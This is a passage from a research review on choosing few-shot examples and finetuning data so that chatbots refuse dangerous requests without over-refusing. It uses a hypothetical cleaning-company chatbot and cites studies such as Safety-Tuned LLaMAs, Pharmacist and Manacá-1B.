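where c is 1.16 for five sets, 1.54 for ten and 2.04 for thirty. In this example the best of ten random sets would score about 78, well above the chosen set's 74.

That figure assumes the employee knows each set's true score. If each score comes from 100 questions, luck shifts it by about 4.6 points either way, and the highest score of the ten is likely to be partly due to luck. If the luck differs from set to set, the winner would score about 80 on the questions used to pick it and about 76 on new ones. The final comparison therefore needs questions that weren't used to choose either set.

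Testing on one task isn't enough either. *Similar Is Not Useful* (2026), a study of how to choose examples for robot control, reports a correlation that seemed to predict almost perfectly where choosing similar examples would help, but it fell from 0.999 to 0.925 and then 0.837 as the researchers added tasks.

### The spread in a real safety test

The imagined spread of 5 points is close to one found in a safety experiment. In *SIA*, Na, Jeong and colleagues (2025) tested vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, on a benchmark called SIUO. Each picture and question in SIUO is harmless alone, but a helpful answer to the two together would be unsafe. The researchers' method has the model work out what the user probably intends, guided by five examples, before it answers. Two examples show innocent questions and three show worrying ones, such as a picture of an empty road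 with the question "What if I just lay down and slept here?"

In one experiment, Na and colleagues kept the two innocent examples and drew the three unsafe ones at random. When they used the same draw for every test question, Google's Gemma3-IT-4B gave safe replies 69.5% of the time on average, with a spread of ±5.5 points. When they made a new draw for each question, the average was 71.0% and the spread was ±3.45 points. The spread was probably smaller because separate draws mix good and bad sets within a single run.

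If the ±5.5 is a standard deviation, a chosen set would have to score about 78.5% to beat 95% of random ones, and the best of ten random sets would score 78% on average. A score of 74% on this benchmark would therefore be very weak evidence that a new selection method beats random selection.

The five examples that Na and colleagues wrote by hand scored 62.3%, lower than about nine in ten random sets would score. The comparison is unfair to the handwritten set because the random examples came from SIUO itself and so resembled the test questions more closely than handwritten ones could. The model scored 28.1% without the method, so using the method made far more difference than the choice of examples.

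### Smaller gains on stronger models

The accuracy of early language models depended heavily on which examples they were given. In *Active Example Selection for In-Context Learning*, Zhang, Feng and Tan (2022) tested 30 random sets of four examples on a 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2. On each of four classification tasks, accuracy with the best and worst sets differed by more than 30 percentage points. Reordering the examples did not fix the bad sets. When the model sorted news stories by topic, accuracy still ranged from 32.7% to 79.6% with every set in its best order.

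Zhang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a policy that picked examples one at a time and received a reward for the accuracy each one added. On tasks the policy had not trained on, it raised GPT-2's average accuracy from 59.6% with random examples to 65.4%, but putting random examples in a better order, without a learned policy, gave 63.5%.

The policy reached 71.6% when it could train on the same task, while the best of ten random sets scored 72.5%. The standard deviation across random sets averaged 11.5 points on the four tasks, so the formula above predicts that keeping the best of ten would gain about 18 points. The actual gain was 12.9 points. Some shortfall is expected because 100 validation questions can't reliably identify the best set and some scores were already near the ceiling.

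The policy's benefit shrank on larger models. It raised the average accuracy of Ada, the smallest GPT-3 model they tried, from 59.0% to 60.1%, but lowered that of Babbage, the next largest, from 70.3% to 68.7%. Curie, larger still, gained 1.8 points, though from a single random set. This may be because larger models are less sensitive to the choice of examples, or because different examples work better for them than for GPT-2. Zhang and colleagues could not afford to train a policy on GPT-3 itself, so their experiment can't separate these explanations.

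The spread across random sets offers some support for the first reason. After a correction for each model's bias towards particular labels, the standard deviation on the news task was 12.0 points for GPT-2 and 4.0 for Ada. In Li and colleagues' tests on newer models, it was only 2.3 points. At that spread, keeping the best of ten random sets would gain about 3.5 points. The tasks differed from those of 2022, so this is only a rough trend.

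Effects were also larger on smaller models in other recent tests. Wang and Jia saw the largest gains from selection on the smaller of their five models. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, studied examples that are correct but harmful, on models including Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4. They put 32 labelled film reviews in the prompt and replaced some with negated versions, such as "I can't say this film is wonderful", correctly labelled as negative. They repeated each condition with 100 random draws.

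The negated reviews lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews, sometimes below the model's accuracy with no examples. The drop was larger for smaller models and for prompts with a larger share of negated reviews. Qiu and colleagues think that many such examples lead the model to treat reversal as part of the rule. A chatbot developer could cause a similar problem by filling the prompt with strange, convoluted questions, even if every reply were right.

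The examples in a prompt can still affect how well a strong model performs. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 sixteen worked geometry problems. It solved 76.0% of the test problems with the examples in their original order and 81.2% when the order moved gradually from one kind of problem to the next. With 128 examples, the gain was 0.2 points on geometry and 2.6 points on questions about detective stories. These comparisons use a single original order, so they don't show how many random orders would have done as well. They also test only the order of the examples, and researchers have seldom tested the choice of examples on leading commercial models.

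### When the prompt holds hundreds of examples

Many-shot prompting is few-shot prompting with hundreds or thousands of examples, and it became practical when models could read much longer prompts. Agarwal and colleagues reported large improvements from it in 2024. They drew their examples at random and reused the same set for every query, according to *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025).

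Retrieved examples have a smaller advantage over random ones in long prompts. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, compared random selection with keyword retrieval on models of about seven billion parameters, averaging over ten random shuffles of the pool. On the banking dataset with 77 categories, retrieval was 51.5 points better with one example but only 4.9 points better with 1,500. A single random example has roughly a one in 77 chance of belonging to the right category, while a random set of 1,500 would include about 19 from that category, which the model can use without retrieval. In the longest prompts, random sets scored at most five points below retrieved ones on any classification task.

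The same arithmetic suggests that random selection would fail the cleaning company if dangerous questions are rare in its pool. If they make up 1% of the pool, eight random examples will include none of them 92% of the time, while five hundred would include about five. So a random draw for a short prompt needs a quota too, for example four refused questions and four answered ones.

Bertsch and colleagues also found that grouping examples by label lowered one model's accuracy by 25.7 points when the prompt held 1,169 examples. A developer with hundreds of refusals and hundreds of ordinary answers should therefore shuffle them.

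A larger comparison found even less benefit from selection. *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (Baek, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested four ways of choosing examples on 18 datasets with Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1. The methods favoured similar examples, varied examples, difficult examples, or an order from easy to difficult. They did significantly better than random selection in only 18 of 216 comparisons. Chance alone would produce about 5 such results if the statistical test was two-sided, or about 11 if it was one-sided.

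Those 18 successes weren't spread evenly:

| Task | Comparisons | Selection significantly better |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | 60 | 13 |
| Reasoning | 48 | 3 |
| Translation | 72 | 2 |
| Summarization | 36 | 0 |

Outside classification, the number of successes is about what chance would produce. In classification, choosing varied examples did best, succeeding in six of 15 comparisons. The results for translation and summarization come from only three runs of each setup, too few to detect a small gain, so they don't prove that selection is useless there. Baek and colleagues suggest that 64 examples cover most of the variety in a dataset, however a developer picks them. When the prompt held few examples, choosing similar ones did particularly well.

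In 2025, Zhang and colleagues argued that chosen examples can still beat random ones if the selection method suits a large fixed set. Their method, gradient matching, looks for a set of examples whose effect on training a small model is closest to that of the whole training set. With 128 examples, it raised average accuracy across nine datasets from 54.0% to 58.9% on Llama3-70B and from 53.2% to 58.1% on Qwen2.5-72B, compared with the average of five random draws.

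Much of the improvement came from one dataset, MNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. On Qwen2.5-72B, accuracy rose by 19 points on MNLI and by an average of about three on the other eight datasets. The gains were smaller on five commercial models, ranging from 1.3 points on GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 to 2.3 on GLM-4-flash. The standard deviation across random sets was 0.5 or less on four of these models, so their gains are probably real. On GLM-4-flash it was 2.2, so about one random set in seven would have done as well as the chosen one.

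Gradient matching also helped less as the prompt grew. On the four largest datasets, its advantage over random selection ranged from 0.4 to 15.7 points with 128 examples, and from 0.1 to 3.9 points with 1,024. Under both methods, scores on two of the four datasets were lower with 1,024 examples than with 128.

The same experiments show that a poor selection method can do much worse than random selection. One method picked the 128 examples that shared the most words with the rest of the pool. With these examples, Llama3-70B averaged 39.8%, 14 points below random selection, perhaps because examples that resemble the rest of the pool also resemble each other. Another method picked sets whose mix of labels was far from that of the test questions, whereas a random draw roughly keeps the pool's mix. A developer can also combine the approaches. Golchin, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Towards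 Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning* by adding a few examples similar to each test question to a large random set that never changes.

### When similar questions need different answers

Choosing examples by similarity works well when questions that look alike have the same answer. For instance, two customer messages about a lost bank card usually belong in the same category. Similarity is less useful for geometry problems, because two problems about triangles may need entirely different proofs.

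Chung and colleagues tested this difference on five models, including Qwen3. For each question, they built one prompt from the most similar examples in the pool and another from the least similar. The most similar examples worked best on the banking questions. On geometry, number theory and detective stories, they consistently did worse than both the least similar examples and the original set, which wasn't selected by similarity. Chung and colleagues attribute this to worked solutions that look relevant but demonstrate the wrong procedure.

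They also checked whether models use the procedures by replacing every worked solution in the prompt with a copy of the first one, while keeping all the questions and final answers. This made almost no difference with 16 examples, but with 128, Qwen3-14B's accuracy on geometry fell from 73.1% to 70.6%. So models do learn something from the steps, though this seems to account for a fairly small part of their accuracy.

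On the same kinds of problem, a model's own solutions made better examples than the solutions supplied with the dataset or those from a stronger model. This held even for some sets in which the final answers were wrong. The advantage was smaller for stronger models. The same approach may be worth trying for refusals, with the chatbot drafting the example replies and an employee correcting them.

The result is similar for school arithmetic. *Don't Take Things Out of Context* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compared retrieved examples, which were similar to the question, with random ones on GSM8K, using three open models and prompts of one, two, four or six examples. Random examples did better in ten of the twelve comparisons. The largest difference was on Llama-3-8B with two examples, where random ones gave 73.6% and similar ones 69.0%. One cause is that models copy details from the examples,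 and a similar example has more details that could plausibly belong in the answer. In a problem about coins, the model used the number of quarters that a jar could hold in the example instead of the number in the question. In *Training-Free Long-Context Scaling of Large Language Models* (2024), the most similar examples did one to two points worse than random ones on two sets of questions about long documents.

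Whether the model reasons before answering may also matter. *Mimicking or Reasoning* (2025) found that retrieved examples helped ordinary vision-language models on three datasets, but did consistently worse than random ones for models that write out their reasoning. It suggests that random examples did better because they show a wider range of ways to reason.

Refusing looks more like classification than geometry, since the model has to decide whether a question is dangerous. On a related task, detecting illicit promotion, *Seeing the Unseen* (2026) found that retrieved examples beat random ones at almost every prompt size. The advantage was greater when the model had to name the type of promotion.

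But the cleaning company's pool contains look-alikes, so similarity doesn't reliably indicate the right answer. *Similar Is Not Useful* reports a close parallel in robot experiments, where two tasks shared a scene and differed only in their goal. When the pool contained examples of both tasks, about half of the five nearest examples belonged to the wrong one, no better than chance. Success rates on the two tasks were 52.5% and 35.0% with similar examples, and 47.5% and 55.0% with random ones. When the pool was restricted to the correct task, choosing by similarity raised them to 70.0% and 47.5%. Sorting the pool by goal therefore helped more than the choice between similar and random examples. This strengthens the case for a quota of refused and answered questions, but robot tasks and refusals are different enough that the company would have to test it.

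Examples can also be chosen by testing how well they work instead of by similarity. In the same robot study, the researchers tried ten random pools of examples for ten runs each and kept the best one. This gave a success rate of 73.8%, compared with 65.7% for choosing by similarity and 77.5% for the study's own, more elaborate method.

The average score can also stay about the same while the model gets different questions right. Yan and colleagues tried 45 random examples, one at a time, on the 1,319 GSM8K test questions. Llama-3-8B's overall accuracy stayed within a range of four points, but it was consistently right or wrong on only 198 questions. Whether it answered the other 85% correctly depended on the example. If refusals behave the same way, two prompts with equal harmful compliance rates could fail on different requests. The company should compare the individual failures before replacing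 one set of examples with another.

### Looking inside the model

Since similarity is an unreliable guide, researchers have looked for a better one in the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading a prompt. In *Activation-Based Active Learning for In-Context Learning*, Osman, Merrett and Middleton (2026) tested whether good examples produce a recognizable pattern in these activations and got a negative result.

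The researchers took about 1,000 candidate examples for each of four tasks, three of which had fixed answer choices; the fourth was GSM8K. They used each candidate as the only example in the prompt before every test question and summarized the activations in several ways, including average size, variance and largest single value. Then they checked whether candidates with high or low values led to better accuracy. They did this mainly on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B, with further tests on two versions of Llama-3.1-8B.

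The rank correlations between activations and accuracy never exceeded 0.33 in either direction, and many were close to zero. Several were statistically significant, but with 1,000 candidates even a weak relationship can be. If both quantities followed normal curves, a correlation of 0.33 would make the top-scoring candidate out of 1,000 about as good as the best of four random ones. On one science test, none of the activation measures ever identified the best example. The examples varied widely in their effect, and some lowered accuracy below what the model achieved with no example.

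Osman and colleagues suspect that each activation mixes many features, and they suggest trying methods that separate these features next. They tested only single examples and fairly small models. Even if the approach had worked, it would have taken a lot of compute. It required about 1.3 million prompts on the science test, and with that many runs a developer who has the right answers could measure each example's accuracy directly.

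### When selection is worth the effort

Choosing examples is most likely to help when a small model has room for only a few of them and similar questions have the same answer. Sorting customer messages by topic with a cheap open model is one such case. With hundreds of examples in the prompt, a shuffled random set is a reasonable default, and a developer who needs another point or two can try gradient matching. For problems that require several steps of reasoning, choosing examples by similarity may make results worse.

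The cleaning company's chatbot is a mixed case, because its prompt is short but its pool is full of look-alikes. A sensible first step is to draw ten random sets, each with fixed numbers of refusals, ordinary answers and answered look-alikes, and keep the one that leads to the fewest errors of both kinds. A more complex method is worth adopting only if it beats that set on fresh questions.

Hardly any of this evidence concerns safety. Na and colleagues scored the safety of a model's replies, but they compared two ways of drawing examples at random and did not test a selection method. *Seeing the Unseen* measured how well a model detects bad content, not how it responds to a bad request. The other experiments used tasks such as banking questions, film reviews, mathematics and robot control.

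Safety tests also need more data than most of these experiments had. Suppose one set of examples leads to harmful replies to 2% of dangerous questions and another to 4%. The company would need about 1,100 dangerous questions for each set to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. It would need a similar number of harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones to detect an equally small difference in over-refusal.

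## How much data finetuning for safety needs, and which data

A training set can hold thousands of examples, far more than a short prompt. Experiments since 2021 suggest, however, that the cleaning company would do better to train on a small, carefully chosen set of refusals than on all it can collect. A few hundred examples can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, and too many can make it refuse harmless ones.

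### The procedure

Finetuning for safety usually takes five steps:

1. Collect dangerous requests of many kinds, along with harmless ones that resemble them. Set some of both aside for testing.
2. Write the answer the model should give to each of the others, or have a stronger model draft the answers and an employee check them.
3. Mix these examples with ordinary ones, such as questions about stains, so that training doesn't make refusal the likeliest response to everything.
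4. Train the model on the mixture for a few passes, often with LoRA.
5. Have the trained model write its own replies to the requests set aside. Count the harmful replies and the needless refusals, add examples where the model fails, and train again.

Researchers call the test in step 5 free generation, because the model generates every word itself. Training software also reports scores, but it computes them on prewritten answers. Those scores can improve greatly while the model's own replies stay the same.

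### Eighty answers for GPT-3

*Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (2021) showed early on how small a training set could be. Solaiman and Dennison, at OpenAI, chose eight sensitive topics and wrote down the position GPT-3 should take on each. On human characteristics, for example, it should treat beauty as subjective. A professional writer then answered 80 questions in 40 to 340 words each. Seventy covered broad subjects such as history and technology, and ten targeted topics the model had handled badly.

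The researchers finetuned eight sizes of GPT-3 on these answers and tested them with 40 new questions. Human raters, who didn't know which model wrote each answer, scored how well it matched the intended position. The finetuned models scored higher than the originals, and the largest model improved most. Only six of the 40 test questions resembled a training question, so the models had learned more than the specific answers in the training data. Accuracy on most tests of general ability changed by no more than one percentage point.

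Solaiman and Dennison also finetuned models on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia. This reduced toxic language less than the 80 answers did, so good prose alone did not explain the improvement. Quality still mattered. On their first attempt, they used poor answers written by one of the researchers, and the finetuned model's output was poor as well.

Eighty examples is not a general minimum. Solaiman and Dennison chose the size of their set by training the largest model on progressively larger sets until three things stopped improving, at about 60 examples: punctuation, answer length and whether the model answered the question at all. These criteria measure the form of an answer, not its values. The researchers also asked whether 80 examples in the prompt would have worked as well, but that prompt would have been too long for GPT-3.

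### A few hundred refusals for LLaMA

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) varied the number of safety examples. They added between 100 and 2,000 dangerous instructions with safe replies to a set of 20,000 general instructions and answers. GPT-3.5-turbo produced the dangerous instructions by rewording questions that people had written to provoke a chatbot into harmful answers. It also wrote the replies, most of them refusals, and the researchers reviewed these by hand. They used LoRA to train three older models: LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B.

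LLaMA 7B finetuned without safety examples gave unsafe responses to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Harmfulness began to fall with only 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 (about 2% to 5% of the finetuning data) reduced it substantially. General ability hardly changed. Accuracy on BoolQ, a reading test with yes-or-no questions, was 77.2% without safety examples and 77.1% with 2,000.

The drawback was over-refusal. Bianchi and colleagues asked 50 harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as where to shoot a photo. The model trained on 2,000 safety examples responded to more than half of them with exaggerated caution. They suspect that the training set contained too few harmless questions of this kind. The 20,000 general examples presumably helped little, because few of them sounded dangerous. A prompt full of refusals has the same problem, and adding more refusals doesn't solve it in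 either case.

A second experiment tested the variety of examples separately from their number. Bianchi and colleagues trained some models on dangerous questions, such as "How do I break into a house?", some on the same requests phrased as instructions, such as "Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house", and some on half of each. The training sets were the same size and covered the same crimes, so only the phrasing differed. The models trained only on questions complied with malicious instructions more often than the others.

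The cleaning company could easily make this mistake, since most customers phrase their messages to a chatbot as questions. If the company finetuned its chatbot on five hundred examples of refusing questions about toxic gas, the chatbot would still be unprepared for a customer who orders it to list the ingredients. The training and test sets should both include questions and instructions.

### Choosing refusals by type and topic

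If variety matters, a developer should be able to get more from the same number of examples by choosing them well. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested this with Bianchi and colleagues' stock of 2,483 safety examples. They first had a classifier sort the examples by whether the request was harmful and whether the reply refused it:

| Request | Reply | An example from the stock |
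|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refuses | How to steal from Starbucks |
| Harmful | Answers safely | Which religions have customs that others find intolerable |
| Harmless | Refuses | What the law says about store robberies in Kentucky |
| Harmless | Answers | How to cook something |

They added 50 examples of one type at a time to 20,000 general ones and finetuned Llama 2 7B on each mixture. Unsurprisingly, refusals of harmful requests reduced harmful output the most. Sorting the examples by type also exposed needless refusals, such as the one about Kentucky law, in a dataset meant to teach good behaviour. A random sample would include some of them.

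Pham and colleagues then compared random selection with three other rules. In the versions described here, each rule chose only among refusals of harmful requests:

- **Balanced:** Sort the refusals into categories of harm, such as theft or hate speech, and draw the same number at random from each.
- **Typical:** Average the embeddings of all the examples in a category and take the refusals whose embeddings have the highest cosine similarity to that average.
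- **Matched:** Compare each refusal with labelled examples from another dataset, assign it to the category it resembles most on average, and take the closest matches in each category.

A scoring model rated replies to 700 harmful prompts from 0 (harmless) to 4 (severely harmful). Without any safety examples the average was 2.37. With them it fell as follows:

| Safety examples added | Random | Balanced | Typical | Matched |
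|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.07 | 2.09 | 2.06 |
| 100 | 1.84 | 1.59 | 1.48 | 1.39 |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.44 |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| 500 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.52 |

Pham and colleagues report a reduction in harmfulness of up to 41% with 0.05% more training data. The 41% corresponds to the drop from a score of 2.37 with no safety data to 1.39 with the matched rule and 100 examples. But 100 examples are 0.5% of 20,000, ten times the stated share. Compared with 100 random examples, the matched rule reduces harmfulness by 24%.

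Even that figure probably overstates the method's benefit. The matched rule always picks the same examples, so 1.39 comes from a single set, and the score was slightly worse with 150 examples than with 100. The balanced rule's scores are more reliable because they are averages over several draws. It beat random selection by 14% with 100 examples and 20% with 150. Based on interpolation in the table, random selection would need about a third more examples to match it. With 500 or more examples, the difference is about as small as the variation between draws.

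The number of examples mattered more than the rule for choosing them. Going from 50 random examples to 250 lowered the score by 1.21, while the best rule never beat random selection by more than 0.45 at the same size. However, over-refusal rose as the set grew, so a developer can't simply keep adding refusals. Selection is useful because it reduces harm without enlarging the set. To use the balanced rule, the cleaning company would mainly need to sort its refusals into groups such as poisoning, self-harm and tampering, and draw equally from each.

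### Choosing examples that survive later training

Some developers let customers finetune a model further, and this can undo its refusals even when the customers' data is harmless. Liu, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *Pharmacist*, try to choose safety examples whose effect will last. Their method learns a score for each candidate example by rehearsing the damage:

1. Turn the scores w into weights that add up to one, so that examples with higher scores count for more.
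2. Take one training step on the weighted examples, which gives model weights θ*.
3. Simulate an attack by taking a small step that makes harmful replies more likely.
4. Measure how improbable the damaged model finds safe replies to 200 validation requests, and adjust the scores to reduce this loss.
5. Repeat many times, then keep the examples with the highest scores.

In symbols, the method looks for the scores w that minimize

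f(θ* − α∇h(θ*))

where f is the loss on safe replies, h is the loss on harmful replies, ∇h is the gradient of h and α is the size of the simulated attack. Moving against ∇h lowers the loss on harmful replies, so it makes them more probable.

To test the method, Liu and colleagues trained Llama2-7B on the chosen safety examples and then on 1,000 further examples, most of them school arithmetic problems but 10% of them harmful. They then measured the share of unsafe replies to 1,000 malicious prompts. With T-Vaccine, a training method designed to make refusals harder to remove, this share fell from 64.3% with 1,000 safety examples to 51.3% with 5,000, while training time rose from 0.3 hours to 3.08. The 0.3-hour figure looks too low, since the other T-Vaccine runs took about 0.6 hours per thousand examples.

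Most of that improvement came from the larger number of examples. Five thousand random examples gave 52.4%, and a gap of 1.1 points on 1,000 prompts could easily be due to chance. But more data did not always help. Training on all 11,604 examples took 7.27 hours and gave 54.6%.

The method had a clearer advantage with ordinary supervised finetuning. The share of unsafe replies was 61.3% with its 5,000 examples, 65.1% with a random 5,000 and 62.5% with the full set. It also beat random selection by 2.7 points on Gemma-2-9B and 4.0 on Qwen2.5-7B, so the advantage is probably real, though small. But it is sensitive to the selector's settings. When the selector processed eight examples at a time instead of ten, the share rose to 65.8%, slightly worse than with random selection. Selection also takes 3.87 hours, which is worthwhile only if the developer reuses the chosen set for several models.

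As with prompts, a bad rule for selecting examples can do much worse than random selection. An earlier method, TaskVary, picks the safety examples least similar to the data that customers will train on. A model finetuned with the 5,000 examples it picked gave unsafe replies 78.2% of the time.

These differences are small compared with the effect of changing the dataset. All the figures above are for examples from BeaverTails, a large collection of questions and answers about harmful topics. Liu and colleagues also used a smaller dataset, RepNoise-Refusal. After later training on arithmetic alone, a model trained on 2,500 random RepNoise-Refusal examples gave unsafe replies 3.4% of the time, compared with 59.7% for a model trained on 5,000 random BeaverTails examples.

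An experiment by Pham and colleagues suggests one reason. They took harmful requests from BeaverTails and had GPT-4o mini write plain refusals to them. At every size they tried, these refusals protected a model better than the answers BeaverTails labels as safe, many of which aren't refusals. Developers should therefore check that the answers show the behaviour they want before ranking them.

### Restoring a refusal takes less data than teaching one

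The experiments that used hundreds of examples either finetuned models with little or no earlier safety training or required the safety behaviour to withstand an attack. A model that learned to refuse and later stopped refusing may need far fewer examples.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, finetuned Llama 3.1 8B on 100 harmful questions and answers, which raised its harmful compliance rate from 1.5% to 95.5%. They then trained it for ten passes on a single example, in which the model declines to explain how to get round security checks, and the rate fell to zero. Finetuning GPT-4.1 on database queries had raised its rate from zero to 12.4%, and training on ten safety examples, the fewest that OpenAI's service accepts, brought it back to zero. The model's score on the database task fell only from 100.0 to 99.8.

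The researchers chose the single example from 256 refusals, looking for one that would bring the model's answers to harmful requests close to those of the original model without changing its answers on the new task. They argue that one example can reverse much of the damage because training on a refusal moves the weights in only a few directions, and the main ones are nearly opposite to those of harmful finetuning.

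The results for Mistral-7B suggest that the single refusal example mostly restores old behaviour. The model complied with 23.6% of harmful requests at first, 98.5% after harmful finetuning and 16.4% after the repair. If one refusal could teach safety from scratch, the last figure should have been much lower. The main tests also included no harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so they would not have detected a rise in over-refusal.

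In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) used 30 training requests to restore safety in VibeThinker-3B, a small model trained to reason at length. Their method makes 30 slightly altered copies of the model, has a judge grade the copies' replies, and moves the model's weights towards those of the copies that did best. The judge gives high grades both to safe replies to harmful requests and to helpful replies to harmless ones. The repaired model gave fewer unsafe replies and kept most of its skill at mathematics.

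Thirty requests are not equivalent to 30 ordinary training examples, though, because the judge grades 900 replies for every update if each copy answers each request once. Claude Opus 4.8 judged both the training and the final test, which may make the improvement look larger than it is.

For the cleaning company, the choice of starting model therefore matters as much as the size of the training set. If the company starts from a commercial chatbot that already declines to explain how to make poisonous gas, the examples mainly have to teach it to respond kindly and mention a helpline.

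### When preference tuning leaves refusals unchanged

Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, document a case in which training seemed to succeed but changed nothing. They tried three times to use DPO to teach Manacá-1B, a Brazilian Portuguese model with 1.7 billion parameters, to refuse harmful requests. The first and third attempts used ready-made pairs of answers, about 28,400 of them in the third, and neither made the model safer.

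In the second attempt, the team paired good refusals with harmful answers the model itself had written. By the end of training, the software reported that the model had moved in the right direction on almost 100% of the pairs. But when the model wrote its own replies to 16 new harmful requests, it refused none. It also complied with all four of the training requests the team tried.

The DPO formula shows how this can happen. The margin reported by training software is βd, where d is the refusal's gain in log-probability minus the harmful answer's. Here the margin reached 1.03 with β at 0.1, so d was 10.3. The refusal's gain accounted for 8.5 of that, making the refusals about 4,900 times more likely (e^8.5).

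A whole refusal may still be unlikely after such a change, because it is a long string of words and may start out with a minute probability. Suppose the first word of a refusal has a probability of 0.001 and the first word of a harmful answer has 0.9 (these numbers are invented). Training makes the refusal's first word ten times more likely, which accounts for 2.3 of the 8.5. The other 6.2 come from later words, which become more likely once the refusal has begun. The model will now begin a refusal about 1% of the time. In nearly all its other replies it starts to comply, so the training on those later words has no effect.

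The training scores don't show this because the software supplies the earlier words of each answer and checks only the probability of the next word. A pair counts as correct whenever d is above zero, even if the refusal is still unlikely. The margin has no upper limit, so a value near 1 isn't a perfect score.

Menezes and colleagues attribute the failure to the model's strong tendency to comply and the small number of preference pairs. Training was also light, with 153 steps at a low learning rate, so the result doesn't rule out teaching refusals with DPO. Because training can fail in this way, the developer must read what the model writes.

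Preference tuning can also make a model less safe if its pairs reward something other than safety. Latif and colleagues tested OLMo 3, an open model whose developers released a version from each stage of training. In the chat branch, the share of unsafe answers on one test fell from 39.0% to 3.0% after supervised finetuning, rose after DPO, and ended at 3.9% after reinforcement learning. DPO also raised the share in the reasoning branch. The data changed from stage to stage, so the choice of pairs, rather than DPO itself, may be responsible.

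### Mixing refusals with ordinary answers

The Manacá team succeeded with supervised finetuning, which trains the first word directly. A target word with a probability of 0.001 adds 6.9 to the loss, and training keeps raising that probability until the word is likely.

Their first mixture in this round contained 1,539 refusals, 145 helpful answers to harmless requests and only 200 general examples. The model refused all 16 harmful test requests, but also half of the 34 harmless ones. Raising the general examples to 1,700 cut over-refusal to 23.5%. The model still refused to help some people who wanted to support a friend in crisis, so the team raised the helpful answers to 280, with extra copies of the best ones about crises. Over-refusal fell to 11.8%, while the model refused 15 of the 16 harmful requests.

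The team then kept the refusals and helpful answers fixed and trained six models with general data making up 10% to 60% of the mixture. Five of them scored as follows:

| Share of general data | Harmful requests refused (of 16) | Harmless requests refused (of 34) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16 | 11 |
| 30% | 16 | 5 |
| 40% | 15 | 3 |
| 50% | 14 | 2 |
| 60% | 15 | 4 |

Menezes and colleagues recommend about 40% general data. The fall from 11 needless refusals to two or three is unlikely to be chance, but the results at 40%, 50% and 60% differ by only one or two requests. The share and the amount of general data also rose together, so the scan can't show which of them matters.

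In a later, larger test, the chosen model refused 97.2% of 218 harmful requests (95% confidence interval 94.1% to 98.7%), whereas the same model before safety training had refused only about 1% to 3%. It also refused 9.2% of 184 harmless requests. An automatic check that looked for typical refusal phrases flagged six replies to harmful requests as failures. When the researchers read them, they found that four were refusals in other words and only one was real compliance.

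No single proportion of safety examples will suit every model. Refusals made up about 44% of Manacá's final mixture, and the model over-refused fairly rarely. Safety examples made up only 9% of Bianchi and colleagues' largest mixture, yet that model was overcautious on more than half of the harmless test questions that resembled unsafe ones. The models and test questions differ too much to compare directly, but the contrast suggests the kind of harmless example matters as well as the amount. The cleaning company should spend part of its writing budget on answered questions about killing mould and moths, which teach the model to tell harmless questions from harmful ones more directly than another thousand questions about refunds.

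## Prompted and finetuned models compared on safe and honest answers

A cleaning company could put example refusals in a model's prompt or finetune the model on them. To learn which works better, it would use the same starting model, refusals and test questions for both methods. Published comparisons rarely keep all three the same. Often the finetuned model was trained on thousands of examples, while the prompted one gets a handful of different examples or a page of instructions. A gap between their scores may come from these differences in data or instructions rather than from the choice of method.

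### Retrieved replies against finetuning in 2023

*Using In-Context Learning to Improve Dialogue Safety* (Meade, Gella and colleagues, 2023) comes fairly close to a fair comparison of prompting and finetuning, though its models are now old. It mainly tests OPT, a family of open models whose replies to hateful messages were often hateful too. The examples came from ProsocialDialog, a dataset of 42,000 conversations in which one person says something objectionable and the other responds constructively. For each new message, the system retrieved the ten conversations with the most similar embeddings and placed them before the message.

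The team also finetuned OPT-6.7B in two ways. They trained one version on the safe replies in ProsocialDialog and a similar collection, mixed with ordinary chat to keep the model from apologizing too much. For the other, they used Director, which adds a safety classifier to the model and lowers the probability of toxic words during generation.

Each version then replied to about 1,000 provocative messages from a different dataset, DiaSafety. All the figures are percentages, and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the head-to-head contests in the last column:

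| OPT-6.7B with | Safe (main classifier) | Safe (Perspective API) | Relevant to the conversation | Contests won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 57.8 | 74.4 | 88.0 | 42.9 |
| Ten retrieved examples | 77.6 | 89.3 | 87.0 | 69.1 |
| Finetuning on safe replies | 74.2 | 94.5 | 73.5 | 41.9 |
| Director | 79.8 | 97.5 | 72.0 | 43.0 |

On the main classifier, prompting with retrieved examples scored 3.3 points above ordinary finetuning and 2.3 points below Director. With 1,000 test messages, gaps of that size could plausibly be due to chance. The ranking also depends on the classifier. Perspective API, which scores each reply without the preceding conversation, rated both finetuned models above the model prompted with retrieved examples. Two other classifiers rated the prompted model above Director (86.1% against 85.3%, and 69.2% against 65.5%).

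The difference in relevance is much larger. Both finetuned models lost about 15 points, and their replies were often safe but dull. When a user claimed that Chinese people cheat at everything, the Director model answered only "Your opinion is quite wrong." The prompted model told the user to stop being so negative about Chinese people.

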